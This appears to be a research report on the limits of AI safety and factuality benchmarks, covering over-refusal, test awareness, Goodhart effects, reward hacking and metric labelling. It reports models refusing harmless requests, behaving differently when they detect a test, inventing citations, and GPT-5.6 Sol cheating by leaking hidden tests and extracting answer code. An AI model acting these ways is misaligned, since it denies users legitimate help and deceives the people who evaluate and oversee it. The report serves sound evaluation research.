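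HarmBench is still useful. The tendencies to refuse direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. The audit doesn't establish that there are exactly three tendencies, since a version with seven, one for each subject area, predicted about equally well. The results also depend on HELM's scoring by two model judges, which the researchers made stricter by counting only a perfect mark from both as a pass. But HarmBench's score combines different tendencies, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests should look at the items that make such requests separately. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend more broadly that capability, robustness of behavior and openness about governance be reported separately rather than as one safety score.

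### Refusing too much

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has a refusal rate of 100%. To catch this, evaluators also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a strong trade-off, in which models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal.

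Even a low over-refusal rate affects many people, because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest, it refuses 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable. It trained GPT-5 on the safety of the output instead, with penalties that grow with the severity of the harm and rewards for helping, even indirectly. If asked which locks are easiest to open without a key, a model trained this way might explain which locks resist picking and suggest calling a locksmith. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was more helpful.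 These are the developer's own results, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, although OpenAI also ran controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

With this kind of training, a model's refusal rate can fall as the model becomes safer. The judge in *AIR-BENCH Live* gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. A model that gives a safe partial answer to every request could therefore score 0.5, the same as a model that refuses half the requests and fully complies with the other half.

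Judging outputs measures harm more directly, but someone still has to decide which outputs are harmful. A judge who reads one answer at a time also won't notice when a user asks ten innocent-looking questions whose answers together form a harmful plan.

### Adding a search tool

Much safety testing covers the model alone, but many people use models that can search the web or a company's files. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They found that retrieval can make a model less safe, and that a safe model can produce unsafe answers even when the documents it retrieves are safe.

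For example, a safety leaflet might list cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that readers can avoid mixing them. A model could use the same facts to answer someone who wants to make the gas. The answer would be true and fully grounded in a harmless document, so it would pass both a fact check and a groundedness check.

A developer therefore can't assume that a refusal rate measured on the model alone applies to the finished product. Repeating the same tests on the product may not be enough. An and colleagues found that some existing red-teaming methods, which attack a model to expose its failures, were less effective when the model used retrieval. An evaluator who relied on them might find fewer failures and wrongly conclude that retrieval had made the system safer.

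### Scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model's general capability has improved, rather than because of work on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of dozens of models, found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety benchmark, up from 70 for the old one. If other models with the same general ability as the new one average 82, the higher score is not evidence that the company's safety work contributed anything. The improvement may still benefit users, because a more capable model may be better at working out what a request is for.

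Greater ability can also create dangers that a benchmark doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 couldn't. GPT-2 had no training in refusing requests, but its answers to requests for weapon designs did little harm because they were worthless.

Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. For example, in a question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on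 other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

Model rankings on two benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal, were often only weakly correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The similarity between two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether both used a model judge than by whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Desai and colleagues say that a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently, so weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. But a buyer who reads that a model "scores well on refusal" needs to know which benchmark was used.

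### Models that recognise a test

Even a benchmark with realistic prompts is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model correctly identifies 85% of test prompts as tests. It refuses 99% of the harmful requests that it classifies as tests and 90% of those that it classifies as real. Its refusal rate on the benchmark is then about 97.7%. If it never misclassifies a real conversation as a test, it refuses only 90% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and its failure rate there is more than four times its failure rate on the benchmark.

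Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models read transcripts of both and answer up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

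These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can do this may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Li and colleagues also couldn't check whether the models answered honestly. All the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mixture of transcripts can change which model looks best at spotting tests.

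The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked, unprompted, on being tested also refused more and got higher safety scores. This doesn't establish that recognising the test changed their behaviour, because a crudely written harmful prompt could cause both the remark and the refusal.

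Experiments that intervene on the model are more informative, but their results differ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two of them. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal signals of test awareness, which changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Both results could be right, since a model may still recognise a test after the remark about it is deleted.

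What a model suspects it is being tested on may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model that suspects a test of instruction-following on formatting from one that suspects a test of adherence to safety guidelines. The overall share of responses that mention a test can change while the share that mentions safety stays the same, so a developer who reduces the overall share may not have fixed the part that matters for safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it.

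*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. That decision was reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the model was less safe than the tests suggested. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test than in use, if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

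### Biology questions and laboratory work

Benchmarks that measure dangerous knowledge, rather than refusals, can overstate a danger. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in 2025 on tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

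Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). On one of those tasks, keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the group with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of one group and 40% of the other would complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect but makes a tripling unlikely. The group with models also got further at 21 of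 22 intermediate steps.

The benchmark scores may still have been accurate. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. About 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

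The trial doesn't show what current models could do for a novice, or what the 2025 models could have done for someone with laboratory training. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. For the narrower question of whether a model can help novices, a low benchmark score would be easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't answer written questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help to someone doing it, but answering them well doesn't establish that a model would help.

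## Why people take the proxy for the property

Most evaluators would agree that a model can faithfully repeat a false document. Yet developers often publish grounding scores as "factuality", and buyers will probably take that word to mean truth. This confusion has several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### From "grounded" to "factually correct"

The labels used for FACTS Grounding can suggest that it measures more than it does. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish accuracy relative to a supplied document from accuracy about the world, and they state that they measure only the first. But they label a fully grounded response "accurate" and call the result a "factuality score".

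Dropping the qualifier "relative to the document" can turn a true sentence into a false one, just as dropping "in the novel" does in "In the novel, firemen burn houses."

The title of Google DeepMind's announcement describes a benchmark for "the factuality of large language models" and doesn't mention that answers are judged against a supplied document. The opening paragraph is about models that produce false information, and the definition of "factually accurate" as fully grounded in the document comes much later. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead* does say that the answers are based on documents, but its headline calls this fact-checking, which would also involve checking whether the document is right.

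In a product document for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google lists the benchmark under "Factuality" and describes it as the "ability to provide factually correct responses given documents and diverse user requests". This description still refers to documents, but it replaces "fully grounded" with "factually correct". By this description, an assistant that repeats the swimming pool's old ticket price has given a factually correct response.

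Google also reports SimpleQA under the same heading, which tests what a model knows without a search tool. One model in the table scores 82.9% on grounding and 8.6% on SimpleQA, so someone who saw only "Factuality: 82.9%" would badly overestimate what that model knows.

Other writers went further. KDnuggets' *Top 5 LLMs to Use According to FACTS Leaderboard* introduces the top models as "some of the most accurate and factually reliable LLMs". An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says that the benchmark helps track progress in "factual reliability and trustworthiness". Both texts also correctly explain that the judges check responses against a document, so their writers apparently understood the procedure and still drew the wider conclusion. These texts don't show what their readers came to believe.

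The drift is avoidable. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling*, an article on the successor to FACTS Grounding, explains the difference between "contextual" and "world knowledge" factuality. But the new version can cause a different confusion, because Cheng and colleagues average four tests into one "FACTS Score". OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus look interchangeable, with scores of 52.0 and 51.3. But on grounding, o3 scores 36.2% and Claude 62.1%, while on questions answered from memory, o3 scores 57.1% and Claude 30.6%. That difference matters a great deal to a law firm that wants summaries of contracts.

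### Answering an easier question

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, describe *attribute substitution*, a habit of mind that may make these labels more misleading. A person who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing. On their account, this happens when the first property is hard to assess, a related one is easy to assess, and the person doesn't reject the easy answer.

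One of their main examples is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Graduate students in psychology read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Another group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The psychology students had apparently judged likelihood by resemblance and ignored how many students each field had. They relied on the sketch even though they had little faith in the kind of personality test it was supposedly based on.

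An engineer choosing between two models is in a similar position. She can't observe how often each model is right, but she can see a score labelled "factuality", and the label gives her no reason to question what the score measures. The Tom W. result suggests that knowing about a benchmark's weaknesses won't always stop her from treating its score as a measure of how often the model is right.

The theory describes quick, intuitive judgements, which Kahneman and Frederick say slower reasoning can correct, so it may apply less well to a company's choice of model, which can take months. An engineer who knowingly uses groundedness as a stand-in for truth because she has nothing better isn't mistaking one for the other. Ranking fields of study is also quite different from reading a results table, so applying the theory to experts and metrics is a plausible guess, not an experimental finding.

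### Trust in answers with citations

People reading a single answer usually see no score, but they may see links. Two experiments from spring 2024 tested whether links make people trust an answer more.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to the top Google results for the answer, while others saw links taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about tax.

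In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. They registered their analysis plan in advance. One group of 785 people saw the answers with references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. The remaining participants saw other designs.

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
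|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| Effect of citations, compared with none | +0.39 (relevant links) | +0.09 (mostly valid links) |
| Effect of bad links, compared with good ones | −0.27 (all links random) | −0.02 (one link invalid) |

The gains are small, about 4% of the scale's range in the first study and 1.5% in the second. In the first study, a single citation produced most of the gain. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, counting relevant and random links together.

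The gains are also less certain than they look, because the main regressions treat each person's ratings of nine or ten answers as independent. Li and Aral ran a further test that reshuffled the assignment to groups, and the effect on trust remained significant (*p* = 0.03).

Both abstracts say that links raise trust even when they are random or wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that links raise trust at all. In the first study, random links left a gain of only about 0.13 over no citations (0.39 − 0.27), and the researchers didn't test whether that differs from zero. In the second, each altered answer had only one bad link. The data are compatible with a loss of up to about 0.05 from that link, roughly half the gain from having references. People hardly reacted to one bad link, but the experiment can't show how they would react if every link were bad.

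One of Li and Aral's nine answers already contained errors when Google produced it. The AI Overview for a question about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References significantly increased trust in this answer too, but it was one of only three topics where they did, so the result could be partly luck.

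Neither study measured what happens when people open a source and read it. Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants held the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers. Those answers got lower ratings, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. When participants checked a random link, average trust was 7.55, which did not differ significantly from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, not just clicks on links. Their participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with references, but showed no sign of noticing when the references were bad.

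Li and Aral also tested marking in orange the statements for which Google found conflicting evidence or no evidence. The marking lowered trust by 0.16, more than references raised it. A company that wants users to trust its assistant therefore has a reason to add links and leave doubtful statements unmarked.

### Why institutions prefer a score

Organisations have their own reasons for treating a score as the property it is meant to measure. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that high scores bring AI companies praise, downloads, citations and public trust. These rewards also encourage safetywashing. Developers, buyers, regulators and journalists all use the same scores for different purposes. A score is easy to obtain, others can reproduce it, and a manager who has to defend a purchase can point to it.

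Branford and Kraft's example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test for hateful and toxic language. An evaluator sends a model's outputs to Perspective, an automatic scoring service, and gets back scores. Perspective has known biases, but its scores became an accepted standard for toxicity and part of larger evaluation suites.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what benchmark designers do. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

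| Feature of the benchmark article | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed (calculated) | 41% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Uses human ratings at least in part | 13.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half the articles gave no evidence of validity, even though the standard was loose enough to count designers merely suggesting that their benchmark better captured what users want.

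The preference for exact matching and the reuse of old material both fit the idea that designers choose what is easy and repeatable. About 43% of the benchmarks took at least some data from existing ones. Bean and colleagues explain the risk of reuse with the AIME contest, which doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger ones. But the review doesn't record designers' motives, and some may have used exact matching because it suited the task.

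A benchmark can measure what its designers intended even if they never argued that it does, but without that argument readers have no reason to believe it. Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that missing evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis, which sells legal databases, advertised that its assistant Lexis+ AI delivered "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the assistant and two tools from a competitor, Thomson Reuters, on about 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. They found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its responses, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4 in 43%.

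The companies disputed what these figures meant. LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfect answers, only that the linked citations were real. On that reading, its advertisement was consistent with the test results, because a real case can fail to support the sentence that cites it. But a lawyer who sees "hallucination-free" could easily miss that the term covers only the linked citations.

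Thomson Reuters said its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. The researchers deliberately included hard questions and some with false premises, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. Both figures could be right for the questions tested, so a law firm would need to know which set of questions is closer to its own work.

### Developers' caveats and the faults of judgement

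Developers aren't to blame for every overreach, and readers who ignore their warnings bear some of the responsibility. Jacovi and colleagues said plainly that they didn't test world knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues describe the original benchmark simply as a test of whether a response is consistent with the document and the request. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a method for improving citations, warns against equating better citations with better factuality, because a correctly cited passage can be false.

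This defence is only partly convincing for FACTS Grounding. People copy a score's name into headlines and product tables but usually leave the caveats in the paper. If Jacovi and colleagues had called their score a "groundedness score", anyone who copied the name would also have repeated the caveat.

A better defence of metrics is that people who judge without them also make mistakes. Two of Bean and colleagues' experts reviewed the same article in 46 of 445 cases, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% figure for evidence of validity therefore depends partly on who read which article. In METR's study, software maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. An outsider can rerun a benchmark and find an error in it, but it is much harder to check an expert's overall impression.

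Simple formulas also have a long record of beating expert judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies comparing the two, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In those studies, however, researchers could compare each prediction with what happened, such as whether a patient recovered. The result favours metrics that someone has tested against the outcome of interest, which the designers of many benchmarks haven't done.

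## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Even a metric that researchers have tested against the outcome it stands for can stop tracking that outcome once someone selects or trains for high scores, because the tests cover ordinary outputs and optimisation favours unusual ones. The damage depends mostly on how large the metric's errors can get and whether the largest occur on bad answers.

### Selection when errors are normal

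Let *G*, for goal, be the true quality of an answer and *M* the score a checker gives it. The difference *ξ* is the checker's error:

$$M=G+\xi$$

Suppose a developer has a model write *n* answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the checker erred in its favour, and the winner usually owes something to both. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer that scores *m* is

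$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,m$$

With a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, the fraction is 0.8. The best of 100 answers then scores 2.8 on average and has a quality of 2.2, while the best of 10,000 scores 4.3 and has a quality of 3.4. The score overstates the quality by a growing amount, but choosing from more answers always raises the average quality of the one selected. An evaluator who knows the two variances can correct the score by multiplying it by 0.8.

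### A few very large errors

Selection can fail badly if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. In the example above, an error of 5 is ten standard deviations from the mean and practically never happens. With a heavy tail, it might happen once in 10,000 answers. An answer with a true quality of 5 occurs only about once in 3.5 million, so nearly every answer that scores 5 is mediocre and has a huge error.

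In a simple version, the checker makes only one kind of large error. It scores honest answers perfectly, so their score *M* equals their quality *G*, which follows a standard normal distribution. But one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker, perhaps by quoting half a sentence in a way that reverses its meaning. These answers score 6 but have a quality of −1.

If none of the *n* answers is an exploit, which has a probability of 0.999*ⁿ*, the best honest answer wins. Otherwise an exploit wins, because only about one honest answer in a billion scores above 6. Write *e<sub>n</sub>* for the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected quality is then very nearly

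$$0.999^n\,e_n-(1-0.999^n)$$

| Answers generated | Chance that an exploit wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −1.0 |

Quality peaks when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from around 100, and by about 1,500 the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the score will think quality is still improving.

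The correlation between *M* and *G* across all answers is about 0.98, which most evaluators would consider very good. A random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1.

Fixing most of the exploits delays the problem. If only one answer in 10,000 were an exploit, the highest-scoring answer would have an average quality of 2.8 when chosen from 1,000 answers, but only 0.8 when chosen from 10,000.

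A high correlation between a proxy and its target in ordinary samples doesn't justify optimising the proxy. The correlation mostly reflects typical answers, but heavy selection picks the few that score highest on the proxy.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens under several error distributions as selection becomes ever stricter. In their main results, the goal and the error are independent.

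If errors and quality are both normally distributed, quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger, although the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls extremely slowly to zero. If quality can only lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, quality rises to a plateau. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, quality rises and then falls back to the average of unselected answers. Only a large error can produce a score far above 1, so such a score carries almost no information about quality.

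Heavy tails can also help. If quality follows a power law with a heavier tail than the errors have, very high scores mostly belong to outstanding answers, and the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers approaches 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by correlation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) looks mainly at what happens to the goal itself, so the two papers use the same terms differently.

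| | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | The correlation among top scorers goes to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. |
| Weak | The correlation among top scorers is near zero. | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The correlation among top scorers is negative. | The goal falls to its minimum. |

The case with normal errors is benign under the second scheme. The case with bounded quality and power-law errors is strong under the first scheme but weak under the second, because quality falls back to its average but no lower.

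The exploit example is also strong in the first sense. About half of the top 0.2% of answers by score are exploits with a score of 6 and a quality of −1. The rest are honest answers, whose scores and qualities both average about 3.4. Within this top 0.2%, a higher score usually means a worse answer, even though the correlation between score and quality across all answers is 0.98.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on selection. If *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between score and goal, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than

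$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

For a correlation of 0.9, this limit is roughly the top half, and for 0.99, the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the limit is a warning about some heavy-tailed errors and shouldn't be used as a general rule. In the exploit example, following it would mean stopping at the top 22%, even though quality keeps improving until the developer picks about one answer in 100. The trouble also starts much later in the paper's own example with power laws for both the goal and the error.

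Independence is a strong assumption. The exploit example breaks it, because all the large errors occur on bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and find that dependence matters little when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error, and *c* the covariance between them. For a high threshold *m*, the expected goal among answers that score above it is about

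$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 if the goal and error are independent, 0.71 if *c* is 0.25, and 1 if *c* is −0.25. A negative *c* means that the checker tends to underrate good answers, so an answer that scores highly anyway must be very good. The numerator, *a* + *c*, is also the covariance between score and goal in ordinary samples. So if everything is normally distributed, an evaluator who finds a positive correlation between the two in an ordinary sample can trust that higher scores will keep meaning better answers.

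When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the goal, optimising the proxy can be disastrous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal can't go below zero and errors tend to be larger when the goal is lower. Stricter selection then pushes the goal towards zero. The goal approaches zero faster if the errors have a lighter tail, because an extreme error then requires an even lower goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet the expected quality of the selected answers falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Confirming that a checker is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad answers therefore doesn't show that it is safe to optimise.

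### Four mechanisms

The mathematics describes what happens to the scores but not how the errors arise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that produce them, which often occur together. All four could affect the airline's baggage assistant described at the start of the report.

*Regressional* failure is the gap between score and quality that ordinary measurement errors produce. Suppose the assistant drafts ten replies and sends the one with the highest groundedness score. That reply is probably good, but the checker probably also scored it too high by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this gap is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, calls this kind of failure the easiest to beat, since statistics can correct for it. The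 two claims are compatible because an evaluator can estimate the gap without being able to close it.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes scores into a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary replies, those with a larger share of supported claims are probably more useful. But once nearly every claim has support, the easiest way for the assistant to gain the last few points is to make only trivial, quotable claims, such as "The airline has rules about cabin bags." *Embedded Agency* considers this kind of failure harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

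In *causal* failure, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose a careful employee keeps the airline's page up to date, so replies supported by the page are usually true. The airline notices this correlation, and a manager has the assistant's most common replies pasted into the page. Those replies are now all supported, but they are no more likely to be true than before.

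*Adversarial* failure involves another party with different aims. The maker of an oversized cabin bag might plant a web page claiming that the airline accepts the bag. An assistant that searches the web could then quote the page and pass the check. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator's own reward changes what an agent aims for, as with the bounty on rats.

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. A more accurate entailment checker would reduce the regressional gap, but it would pass the pasted replies and the planted page even more reliably.

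### Training on a grounding reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested the effect of training a model on a groundedness score. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages. After training, the researchers measured how often the model's answers contained the correct short answers stored with each question. The reward did not include this measure.

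The reward favours copying because a sentence lifted from a passage nearly always has support in it. In human-labelled data, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If *s<sub>a</sub>* and *s<sub>c</sub>* are the shares of self-written and copied sentences that have support, and *r* is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

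$$R=s_a+r(s_c-s_a)$$

With those error rates, increasing *r* from 40% to 80% raises the reward from 92% to 96%, even though the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of ambiguous factual questions. "Empty sentences" are sentences that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. In the last two rows, training includes a penalty, either for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) or for copying.

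| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

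Training on the reward alone brought the groundedness score close to its maximum, while the match with the stored answers fell by 18 percentage points. Readers therefore got less correct information from answers with a higher score. The fall doesn't establish that more of the model's statements were false, because a 14-word answer has room for fewer correct facts than a 74-word one.

The penalties replaced one problem with another. With the copying penalty, the model refused to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions, and most of the sentences it did write were empty.

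Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question does, and that the passages support. Their method also compares sentences with one another, so that a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of self-written sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. But two model judges that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers about level with those of the untrained models. The method also rewards supported sentences whether or not they are true, so a model trained this way would still repeat an outdated baggage page in its own words.

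Rewards aimed more directly at truth have similar problems. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes training a model on factual precision, the share of its claims that hold up when checked. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised this win rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the original model's. When the researchers gave much more weight to detail, the model made 88% more factual claims, and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

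Another remedy is to make one reward depend on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training run that added rewards for desirable behaviour to a reward for correct answers. At step 1,302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling, and only a separate accuracy test revealed the decline. The book recommends giving the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. This closes this loophole, but it requires a way to check correctness during training, and evaluators often use a proxy because they have no such check.

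### Invented citations

The evidence that ordinary training rewards models for invented citations is weaker. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate much more in post-trained models. A control prompt that only asked for a longer answer showed that length did not account for the whole difference.

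Naboulsi also trained a model to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. An evaluator who didn't check sources would therefore reward invented citations. But Naboulsi did not change the reward during training to see whether invented citations increased, and following an instruction to cite sources could produce the same pattern. He had also predicted that post-training would raise the rate of invented citations most where inventing one was most tempting, but it did not, and his own verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

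### Models that exploit the scorer

A capable enough model can look for exploits instead of finding them only by chance. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

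| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

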